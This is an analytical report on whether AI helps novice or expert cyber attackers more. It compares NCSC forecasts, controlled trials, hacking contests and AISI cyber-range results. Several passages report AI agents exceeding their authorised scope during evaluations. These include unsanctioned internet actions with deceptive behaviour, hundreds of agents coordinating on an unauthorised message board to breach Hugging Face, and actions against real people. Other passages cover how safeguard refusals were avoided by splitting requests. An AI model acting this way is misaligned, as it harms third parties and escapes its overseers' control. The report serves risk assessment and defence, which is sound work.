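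Carrying out cyber attacks with AI may still require skill. Bengio and colleagues point out that models that do well on tests where they can read a program's source code do not reliably do well against targets whose code the attacker can't see. Results also vary a lot with difficulty. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

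### How novices were supposed to benefit

The 2025 assessment repeats the phrase "from a low base" but describes in more detail how the uplift reaches novices. The analysts thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would try to bypass the safeguards of available models and of commercial AI tools that companies use to test their own security. These criminals would then rent out the result as a service. Novice criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists would use it for opportunistic information gathering and for disruption. In 2024, the analysts were already almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay.

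On this account the two readings depend on each other, because novices improve when more capable people have something to sell them. It also suggests a limit on how far novices can rise, since a seller has little reason to rent out his best methods cheaply, and the police can arrest him. (The analysts draw neither conclusion.)

The forecast of a rental market has held up. Bengio and colleagues describe underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, which lower the skill needed for an attack. But novices may no longer need these sellers if Claude Code works as well for them as RAND reported. The 2024 judgment that novices would get no help with lateral movement has probably held up worst, because an agent can do that step for them. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, Britain's AI Security Institute notes rapid progress by agents on realistic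 attack scenarios.

Both NCSC assessments support both readings, depending on the task and the attacker's tier. For getting into accounts, the analysts' expectations were close to the ceiling reading, with a qualification about where novices start. For zero-days and advanced malware, their expectations fit the multiplier reading, possibly with new abilities for the most capable states. They expected all attackers to benefit from AI that quickly reads stolen files and picks out the valuable ones. A sentence quoted from either document without its task and attacker can support nearly any position in the dispute.

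### The forecast about automation

Much of this division depended on NCSC's 2025 judgment that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027. NCSC wrote that "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop". If so, a novice can't run an advanced attack, however good the tools are. Skilled attackers would almost certainly keep automating parts of the attack chain, such as finding flaws or altering malware quickly enough to avoid detection, and would become faster.

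Nine months later, the evidence was still mostly consistent with that assessment. Bengio and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world. In the closest case, which an AI company disclosed in November 2025, an attacker used the company's models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, and people stepped in only at critical decisions. Agents lost track of what they had already done, ran irrelevant commands and failed to recover from simple errors. People therefore set the strategy, broke the operation into smaller tasks and intervened when the agent got stuck. These jobs are easier for someone who knows how an intrusion should go.

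That case had already weakened the 2024 forecast that sophisticated uses would highly likely be limited to attackers with their own training data, because the attacker used a company's ordinary product. In August 2026 NCSC published a statement by its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, about incidents during evaluations of frontier models. The models had carried out unsanctioned actions on the open internet, in some cases with what he called human-like deceptive behaviour. No criminal or spy was steering them. The incidents undermine the assumption that a skilled person must stay in the loop for a model to do harm on real systems, though they don't prove that attackers can automate an advanced campaign. They count less against the analysts than they seem to, because "unlikely" allowed for about one chance in three.

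### Old methods and new attackers

Officials and researchers agree that AI has so far mostly improved existing ways of attacking. In 2025 the NCSC expected existing techniques to evolve but did not expect new ones. Bengio and colleagues found that AI had mainly accelerated or scaled existing methods. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in a November 2026 speech that AI had created no new ways to attack, but that people could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a once unimaginable scale and pace.

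This concerns attack methods, while the ceiling reading concerns what people can do, so it doesn't support the multiplier reading. A beginner who carries out a ten-year-old kind of attack for the first time has invented nothing, but he can do something he couldn't do before. To tell the readings apart, an investigator would have to know what each attacker could have done without AI.

Bengio and colleagues come closest to asking this in their comparison of attack trends between 2024 and 2025, and their answers differ by type of attack. They judged it very likely that AI had contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. They thought AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably secondary to other causes, but that some attackers would have been unlikely to act without it. This is a modest version of the ceiling reading. For the development of attack code,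 they found it unclear whether AI had enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of sophistication. They also warn that a rise in recorded attacks may come from better detection. Two years after the NCSC's table, they could say in a large expert survey that both criminals and state groups were using AI, but not how much either had gained.

### What the agencies said in 2026

The tone changed in June 2026, when the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) issued a joint warning to business leaders. They wrote in their *statement on the AI shift in cyber risk* that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors and increases the speed and complexity of attacks", which covers both readings. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations within months, and warned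 that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months. Horne was among the signatories, and his agency's forecast to 2027 was then 13 months old.

The statement doesn't rank attackers or tasks, and it uses none of the calibrated terms. It is a call to action for company boards, so these omissions don't prove that the agencies had abandoned the distinctions. Its five recommendations, such as installing security updates faster and replacing unsupported systems, would help against either kind of attacker. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies also expect AI to improve defence over time. In 2024 the NCSC said more work was needed to find out how far such gains would offset the threat.

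The NCSC used the same calibrated terms in its forecasts for infrastructure such as energy and transport. In 2025 it saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. In June 2026 Horne gave a lecture at RUSI, a British defence think tank. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC now thought attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale across such infrastructure. By November the NCSC thought it highly likely that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on this infrastructure by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*.

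On the NCSC's scale, that is a rise from just under 50% to 80–90% in 18 months. But the three forecasts describe different events, and the last is comparatively easy to fulfil because it takes only one attack. They also concern different attackers. Ransomware is mostly a criminal business, whereas the 2025 forecast was about advanced attackers, and Horne attributed 75% of the attacks on British infrastructure to hostile states.

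The November forecast comes from *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's annual review for the year to August 2026. The agency judged AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. This is close to the view that AI mainly multiplies strong attackers. But the review also describes attacks as "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute", according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, and easier attacks help beginners too. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: flaws in systems exposed to the internet, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote access services. Novices and states both use these routes, so we can't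 tell from the figures which of them AI helped more.

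## What happens when people of different skill get AI help in controlled tests?

An experiment can show, on a small scale, what people would have achieved without AI. Researchers give AI to some volunteers but not others, set everyone the same hacking tasks and compare the results. If the volunteers differ in skill, the comparison also shows who gains more.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports a test Meta ran on 62 of its own staff, some of them experts and some novices. People who could use Meta's largest Llama 3 model did not complete significantly more of a simulated attack than people who had only a search engine. Novices may have benefited slightly. Results varied so much from person to person that the study could have detected only a large effect, so it is weak evidence even about the models of 2024.

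### RAND's randomised trial

The trial that RAND ran for Britain's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026 had 157 participants and used much better models. The institute wanted to study attackers below the level of expert hackers, so the participants were novices and a more technical group, some of whom had a background in security. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use AI, so the two halves should have differed in little else.

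The AI tools were chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could ask for advice or code but had to carry out the attacks themselves. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and they included three complete attack chains of varying difficulty. Participants had eight hours.

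Almost nobody finished the more difficult chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. All of these figures support the ceiling reading, but most of the trial's estimates, including those for speed, were not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

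A rough calculation shows why a trial of 157 people can't measure these gains precisely. Suppose half were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 20% finished without AI and 38% with it. The margin of error on that 18-point gain would be about 20 points either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to nearly 40 points. It is even harder to establish that novices gained more than technical participants, because that depends on the difference between two uncertain gains. On similar assumptions, the margin of error on the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would be about 30 points, and reducing it to 13 would take roughly 800 participants.

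The speed figures are also limited because they cover only the people who finished. If AI helped some weak participants finish who would otherwise have given up, they probably took a long time and would lower the AI group's average speed, so the real gain might be larger than 2.2 times. It might also be much smaller, because so few people finished.

Each attack chain in the trial was a series of questions, and AI helped novices most on the first ones. This may be the trial's most useful result. The researchers call it "onboarding" uplift. They interpret it as AI giving people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step ("execution" uplift). This pattern resembles the hypothetical attacker who improves at the early steps but remains stuck at the fourth.

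The same pattern could also arise if few novices reached the later questions, because AI would then have had little opportunity to help them there. If AI helped partly by keeping volunteers motivated, that effect may not carry over to criminals, who have money to motivate them. But real beginners also have weeks rather than eight hours, and once past the confusing first stage they can use that time to learn the rest. RAND's researchers advise anyone measuring uplift to concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a small further gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

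Refusals also held participants back. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from commercial models with their safeguards on.

### Beginners and their code

Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, studied only beginners. They wanted to know whether language models had become a new source of code for "script kiddies", low-skilled attackers who run code that other people have written. They designed eight offensive tasks that such attackers might realistically attempt and divided each into steps that experts had checked. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with code from mid-2025 AI models and others with only the internet.

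On average, the novices with AI code got 0.88 steps further, a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and the AI group completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. The researchers also calculated an effect for each task and combined the eight to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person with AI would do better than a randomly chosen person without, where 50% means no difference. The estimate was 59%, with an interval from 46% to 72%, so this analysis can't rule out that AI made no difference. The researchers attribute this to the small number of tasks.

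Weaker novices gained more than stronger ones. Among people who had completed tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed on average 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain may not be due to AI, because someone whose poor result without it was partly bad luck would probably have done better the next time anyway.

An intrusion succeeds only if every step does, so completing an extra step matters mainly if that step used to stop people. An average over eight different tasks can't show whether it did.

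The same researchers tested ten models separately and found that they rarely refused a request for one small step of an attack, even when the same model recognised the danger in another evaluation. Models may have refused in RAND's trial but not here because these researchers had already split each attack into innocent-looking pieces. A beginner who doesn't know the steps has to ask for the whole attack, which is more likely to trigger a refusal. Safeguards of this kind probably hinder novices more than experienced attackers, and so make the measured uplift of novices smaller than it would be with an unrestricted model.

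### Novices against experts on one skill

The best evidence that directly compares novices with real experts covers only one skill, reverse engineering. This means working out what a program does from the finished program, without its source code. Attackers need it to find flaws, and defenders need it to understand malware. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 novices and 24 experts and gave each two puzzles of similar difficulty, allowing AI on one chosen at random. Two graders scored every written solution from 0 to 8, and the researchers divided the score by the minutes taken.

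AI almost doubled the rate at which novices scored points, from about 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute (a 98% increase before rounding). The experts improved only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. The researchers could not distinguish the rate of novices with AI from that of the experts, but with 24 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The study also offers a reason for the pattern. Models such as GPT-4o were good at recognising standard algorithms that are described online, and correctly named 85% of the functions that contained them, against 66% for people. On other functions, the models' 57% was not significantly different from people's 65%. So AI supplied knowledge that experts mostly had already and was little help with unfamiliar code. It sometimes harmed experts' work by pointing them to vulnerabilities that did not exist.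 A newer model that understood unfamiliar code could help experts a great deal, and this explanation for the novices' advantage would then no longer hold.

Studies also use the word "novice" differently. In this one, novices reported two years of experience on average and had already used AI for reverse engineering, so many of them could probably recognise a bad answer. The participants RAND called novices were presumably less able to do that, and a would-be attacker with no background would be less able still.

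Outside security, researchers disagree about whether AI narrows gaps in skill. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of data science, reviews earlier work on programming with AI. Some researchers found that prior experience significantly increases the benefit, some found no significant relationship, and some found that AI hindered experts.

### What contests add

Hacking contests attract more people than laboratory trials, and the people in them try hard. Most are Capture the Flag contests, in which teams solve hacking puzzles for points. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new puzzles. The researchers provided an assistant based on Claude models and recorded 2,299 messages. Because everybody had the assistant, the study can't measure how much it improved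 performance, but it does show who used AI well.

Participants with AI experience did much better. Among people who knew little about hacking, 64% of those with AI experience reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those without it solved one puzzle or none. Participants experienced with AI succeeded in 62% of their exchanges on a task, against 27% for the others. The researchers measured AI experience by how many security puzzles a person had already solved with AI, so the experienced group had also practised hacking. The results therefore don't clearly show that skill with AI can make up for missing hacking knowledge.

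In their messages to the assistant, novices often pasted in the whole puzzle and told it to solve it, and when that failed they tried again in the same conversation with no new information. On harder puzzles they followed a wrong idea for a long time because they couldn't tell that it was wrong. Experts told the assistant what they suspected and what they had already observed, which steered it towards a workable approach. Novices using AI received 91% of the recorded refusals. One of these novices had asked the assistant for a target's social security number.

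A few beginners did much better by asking questions and trying to understand the answers. One participant with no experience in any of the contest's subjects solved several puzzles this way, and said afterwards that they could not have done so without AI. They said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

A single case from Austria gives a similar picture. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a student used an agent framework to attempt five puzzles from a national contest. She had about six years of work experience in running computer systems but no hacking experience. She solved four of the five, including the hardest, which took her four hours compared with an average of 7.7 for the contestants who reported solving it. Another took her seven hours against an average of 1.8, partly because the agent could not use one of the necessary tools.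 She gave up on the fifth after ten hours and twenty attempts. The contestants were 29 people who had tried the puzzles the year before and answered a survey, so some of these averages come from only a few people. The student was one of the study's two authors, and nobody knows how she would have done without AI. Her case shows that an IT professional with no hacking experience could perform in the range of intermediate contestants, even with the models of early 2025.

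The largest comparison comes from a company, Hack The Box. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers NeuroGrid, a three-day contest with 36 puzzles in November 2025, and compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human direction with 958 teams that did not use them. It found that 87 of the 120 teams with agents solved at least one puzzle, compared with 441 of the 958 without. Teams with agents were also faster and solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the others.

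| Teams compared | Solve rate with agents, relative to teams without | Speed with agents, relative to teams without |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The advantage in solving puzzles shrinks towards the top of the ranking, and the advantage in speed grows. Hack The Box sums up the elite teams as "Much Faster, Not Much More Capable", which is very close to the multiplier reading. At the bottom, the teams with agents were slower than comparable teams without them, by 12.5% according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), and often got caught in unproductive loops. (The article describes the figure of 4.1 as an increase in the elite teams' output. It is actually a comparison of the median times that teams took over puzzles they solved.)

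These numbers need correcting before they can count as evidence about uplift, because the teams chose for themselves whether to use agents. A team that had set up an agent, connected it to its tools and paid for the model was probably keener and more experienced than the average team without one, so some of the advantage would have existed anyway. Hack The Box also sells security training, and its main advice to readers is to train their staff in both security and the use of AI. That is a reason to be careful about its conclusions, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

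The figure of 3.2 is also partly a result of how the company calculated it. For each puzzle, it divided the solve rate of teams with agents by that of teams without, then averaged the 36 ratios. Suppose 80% of teams with agents solve one puzzle and 60% of the others do, a ratio of 1.3. On a second puzzle the rates are 10% and 1%, a ratio of 10. The average ratio is 5.7, although teams with agents solved only about 1.5 times as many puzzles overall. Puzzles that hardly anyone solves can dominate an average like this. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle, the overall solve rates were 27% with agents and 16% without, a difference of 11 percentage points and a ratio of 1.7.

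The figure of 4.1 probably depends on very few teams. Five per cent of 120 is six.

The most serious problem is that the company sorted teams by their place in the contest, which depended partly on how well their AI worked. Beginners whose agent solved twenty puzzles would finish high, so elite teams may seem to gain the most speed from AI partly because AI helped put them among the elite. Professionals whose agent kept failing would finish low, so the slowness of the low-ranked teams is poor evidence that AI harms beginners.

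Data from a later contest has the same limitation. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a 2026 review of its competitions, found that 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. The company warns that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. Strong teams may have been the first to adopt them.

### Why the studies disagree

The four main comparisons of people with and without AI produced these results:

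| Study | Form of AI | How the researchers ranked skill | Less skilled people | More skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Chatbots | Background | 18 points more likely to finish the easiest attack | 5 points more likely |
| Che and colleagues | AI-written code | Results (all were novices) | Closed 47% of the gap to the best novices | Not tested |
| Basque and colleagues | Assistant inside a reverse-engineering program | Participants' own statements | 98% more understanding per minute | No significant change |
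| Hack The Box | Agents under human direction | Place in the contest | 12.5% slower | 4.1 times faster |

The three academic or RAND studies lean towards novices gaining more, while Hack The Box's speed figures suggest the opposite. Differences in how the studies ranked skill explain some of this disagreement, but differences in task difficulty alone can produce one like it.

In a hypothetical example, novices score 0 on average on a scale of hacking skill and professionals score 2. Individual performances vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. AI adds 1 point to everyone's score. An easy task requires a score of at least 0, a moderate one 1.5 and a hard one 3. The table shows the share of people who complete each task.

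| Task | Novices, without and with AI | Gain | Professionals, without and with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% and 84% | 34 points | 98% and 99.9% | 2 points |
| Moderate | 7% and 31% | 24 points | 69% and 93% | 24 points |
| Hard | 0.1% and 2% | 2 points | 16% and 50% | 34 points |

The AI helps both groups equally, but researchers would reach different conclusions depending on which task they set. On the easy task, the professionals are already near 100% and can't improve (a ceiling effect, unrelated to the ceiling reading), so a researcher would conclude that AI makes novices capable. On the hard task, the novices are so far from succeeding that the help doesn't show (a floor effect), so a researcher would conclude that AI multiplies experts.

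Floor effects probably account for RAND's results on the harder chains. A trial in which almost nobody succeeds can show that AI wasn't enough, but not that it was useless. A 2025 laboratory trial in biology had the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of novices with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without, although the ones with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps. Ceiling effects probably account for part of Hack The Box's result for elite teams, since a team that already solves most of the puzzles can improve mainly in speed.

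Whether the AI is a chatbot or an agent matters at least as much. With a chatbot, the person runs every command and reports the results. In the university contest, many participants came to do little more than this, typically running the assistant's suggestions within 23 seconds and rejecting fewer than 1% of them. An agent runs the commands itself. Tang and colleagues ran agents on the same puzzles without human help, using the same models that the participants had, and the best agent would have come second in the contest for less than $100 in fees. When RAND later gave its own trial's tasks to an agent, the agent solved them all. Trials with chatbots therefore underestimate what a novice can do today. They may also underestimate what an expert can do, since an expert could direct several agents at once, which none of the randomised studies tested.

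None of the studies included members of a state hacking team. The closest participants were people with six years of reverse-engineering experience and the best teams in a public contest. They worked alone or in small teams for hours or days on tasks designed to be solvable. A state team can spend a year on a single target, with its own tools, its own zero-days and specialists for each step. An assistant that supplies textbook knowledge would probably help such a team little, but an agent that takes over routine work might help it a lot. If AI mainly multiplies strong attackers, a state team should be able to attack more targets, but the trials can't measure this because participants who finish their tasks early can't go on to attack another company.

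## Does the operator's skill still matter when an AI agent runs the attack?

The volunteers in RAND's trial had a chatbot and eight hours, and nearly all failed the harder attack chains. RAND's researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. RAND reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, with model fees totaling less than $20 for all of them. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when programs hung.

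RAND concludes that the hard challenges are now open to anyone who can install Claude Code, which some non-technical people will still find daunting, though a chatbot can help them. RAND also considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Novices used to need malicious code from somebody more skilled, but Claude Code writes and runs it on demand.

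However, the follow-up included no novices. RAND's researchers typed the prompts, and they knew that every challenge had a solution. A real beginner might give up early or believe an agent that wrongly reported success. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same system. RAND treats this as a warning to defenders, because a half-repaired system is easier to attack a second time. It is also a reason for some caution about the results, since the volunteers had no such head start. But neither problem seems big enough to explain a change from almost no completions to all of them.

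### Complements and substitutes

An AI agent that can do the whole attack makes the operator's skill less valuable (a substitute). A chatbot already replaces some skill on easy tasks, which may be why novices gained in several of the trials. On hard tasks, a chatbot makes hacking skill more valuable (a complement), because the user has to judge its suggestions, carry them out and notice when they are wrong.

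The change from one to the other is gradual. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the agent has the same chance of completing each on its own. When it fails, the operator may be able to rescue it, and a novice manages this 10% of the time and an expert 70%. If the agent's chance is *a* and the operator's chance of a rescue is *r*, the chance of getting through a step is *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*. With these invented numbers, the whole attack succeeds this often:

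| Agent's chance per step | Novice operator | Expert operator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 0% | 3% | 3 points |
| 50% | 0.25% | 20% | 19 points |
| 90% | 39% | 74% | 35 points |
| 99% | 91% | 97% | 6 points |

With an agent that gets each step right half the time, the expert succeeds nearly 80 times as often as the novice. With an agent that gets 90% right, the expert succeeds only 1.9 times as often, but the gap in percentage points is larger. The expert's skill stops mattering much by either measure only when the agent is almost perfect. Better agents can therefore widen the percentage-point gap for a while before nearly eliminating it.

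This may explain why evidence from 2025 and 2026 seems to conflict. In the largely automated intrusion of November 2025, people had to help the agents when they got stuck, so the operators' skill probably mattered a great deal. RAND's agent in 2026 needed almost no such help. The calculation leaves out an expert's other work, such as choosing victims and staying hidden.

### How far agents get alone

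Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far agents get without an operator in "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports on ten runs each by two Anthropic models. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview, a more capable model announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three runs.

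Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps includes three complete runs totaling 96 steps, so the seven failed runs must have averaged only about 18, barely more than Opus 4.6. The model often got stuck around the middle of the attack, but when it got past that point it could finish. An operator who could help at the difficult steps would have been very valuable in those seven runs.

That opportunity shrank within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an earlier AISI evaluation in which it finished two of ten, though results from so few runs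 can vary a lot. Later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 came close to completing the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

AISI also estimates a model's "80% time horizon", the length of hacking task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long an expert would take. AISI timed experts completing over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

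In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, every time it tried.

Dropping any single model from the data keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend looks solid. The evidence on long tasks is weaker because it depends on those six, few of which experts have timed. The longest takes 12 hours, so AISI can't tell at what length the newest models would start to fail.

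An agent's time horizon is a rough guide to how often the operator has to use their own knowledge. If the agent can reliably complete only tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, the operator has to divide a 20-hour attack into dozens of small pieces, put them in the right order and check each result, which requires knowing how an intrusion works. If the agent is reliable on eight-hour tasks, there may be only two or three such decisions, and a novice could guess right or ask the agent to make them.

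### A hardened network

The Last Ones is a weakly defended network, and its builders planted a route through it. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate networks for office work, administration and research. Its protections include software that automatically blocks suspicious programs. The attacker's goal was to take administrative control of the research network, and nobody planted a route to it. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to reach that goal, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

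AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
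| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed the weakly defended range but came nowhere near succeeding reliably on the hardened one. The results from RAND's agent are therefore good evidence about vulnerable systems but not about well-run ones.

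The two newer models received the objective and nothing else. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. This is the kind of work for which a novice operator would be no use at all and for which, until recently, an agent needed an expert. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. (The five hours in many headlines was the fastest run.)

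An expert operator can't improve on a perfect success rate, but he might still save time. If he could make every run as fast as the fastest, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, GPT-6.2 Astra would work almost three times as quickly. On a network like this one, the expert's advantage over a beginner would then be mainly speed.

Several things made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The range had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to attacks, and AISI had to disable one of Windows's stronger protections because of a technical limitation. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most companies use.

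A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they in effect began inside an already breached network. The results therefore don't show whether they could have got in from outside. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human steering the agent might all improve the results.

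Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. Zero Energy may be better protected than many of those networks.

### Break-ins during tests

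In 2026, agents also broke into real organisations while their developers were testing them. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found in its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, coordinating through an unauthorised message board. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

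AISI had a similar incident while comparing two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the agents used this access for sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

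These cases are strong evidence for one narrow claim, that agents can break into a real company even when the people running them contribute no hacking skill during the attack and don't know it is happening. Nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a victim or guided the agents to it. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

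They are much weaker evidence about what a beginner can do, because the developers had unreleased models and very large computing budgets. If a single agent has a 1% chance of finding a way into a company, it will almost certainly fail, while at least one of 1,200 independent agents will almost certainly succeed. A novice with a $20 budget is in the position of the single agent. Independence is a simplifying assumption, since real agents share the same blind spots and, in this case, also shared their findings.

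We can also learn little about stealth from the incidents. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion within days. Companies disclose the break-ins they find, so we can't tell from these cases how often agents failed, or whether any got in unnoticed.

### Skill built into the software

The software around an agent's model, usually called a harness or scaffold, connects the model to tools, tracks its progress and restarts it after failures. An expert may have built that software, so a novice's attack can still depend on expert skill.

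Early agents depended heavily on human expertise. Anthropic's *Cyber toolkits* reports tests on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. No model completed a multi-stage attack without Incalmo, a toolkit that specialists had built partly for these scenarios. In a later Anthropic comparison, a newer model supplied some of that expertise itself. With ordinary security tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 stopped while it was still exploring the network. It got further with Incalmo, which handled the software flaws automatically. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with only the ordinary tools, recognised a well-known flaw from its own knowledge and identified it as the way in.

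But the harness, the software built around a model, makes a big difference. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm and government contractor, scored 18 models on hacking, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13 points, compared with 80 for Mythos. When the firm paired Sonnet 5 with an attack harness, it rivalled Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Anthropic likewise expects the software attackers build around a model to distinguish dangerous groups from others more than the number of techniques they know does.

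Whether this favours strong attackers depends on who has the harness. A state team can build a good one and keep it secret, which would preserve its lead even if everyone had the same model. But a harness is software, so an expert needs to build it only once. After a criminal sells it or a researcher publishes it, a novice can use it without understanding it. RAND's agent, for instance, ran in an ordinary commercial product. The models are also spreading, since openly published ones trail the best closed ones by only months.

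Safeguards may require a different skill, because an operator may first have to persuade a commercial model to help. RAND's challenges and AISI's ranges only show what an agent does when it cooperates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't distinguish between amateurs and experts, but if refusals hinder novices more, as they seemed to in the controlled tests, safeguards preserve some of the advantage that experts would otherwise lose.

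### What a skilled operator could still add

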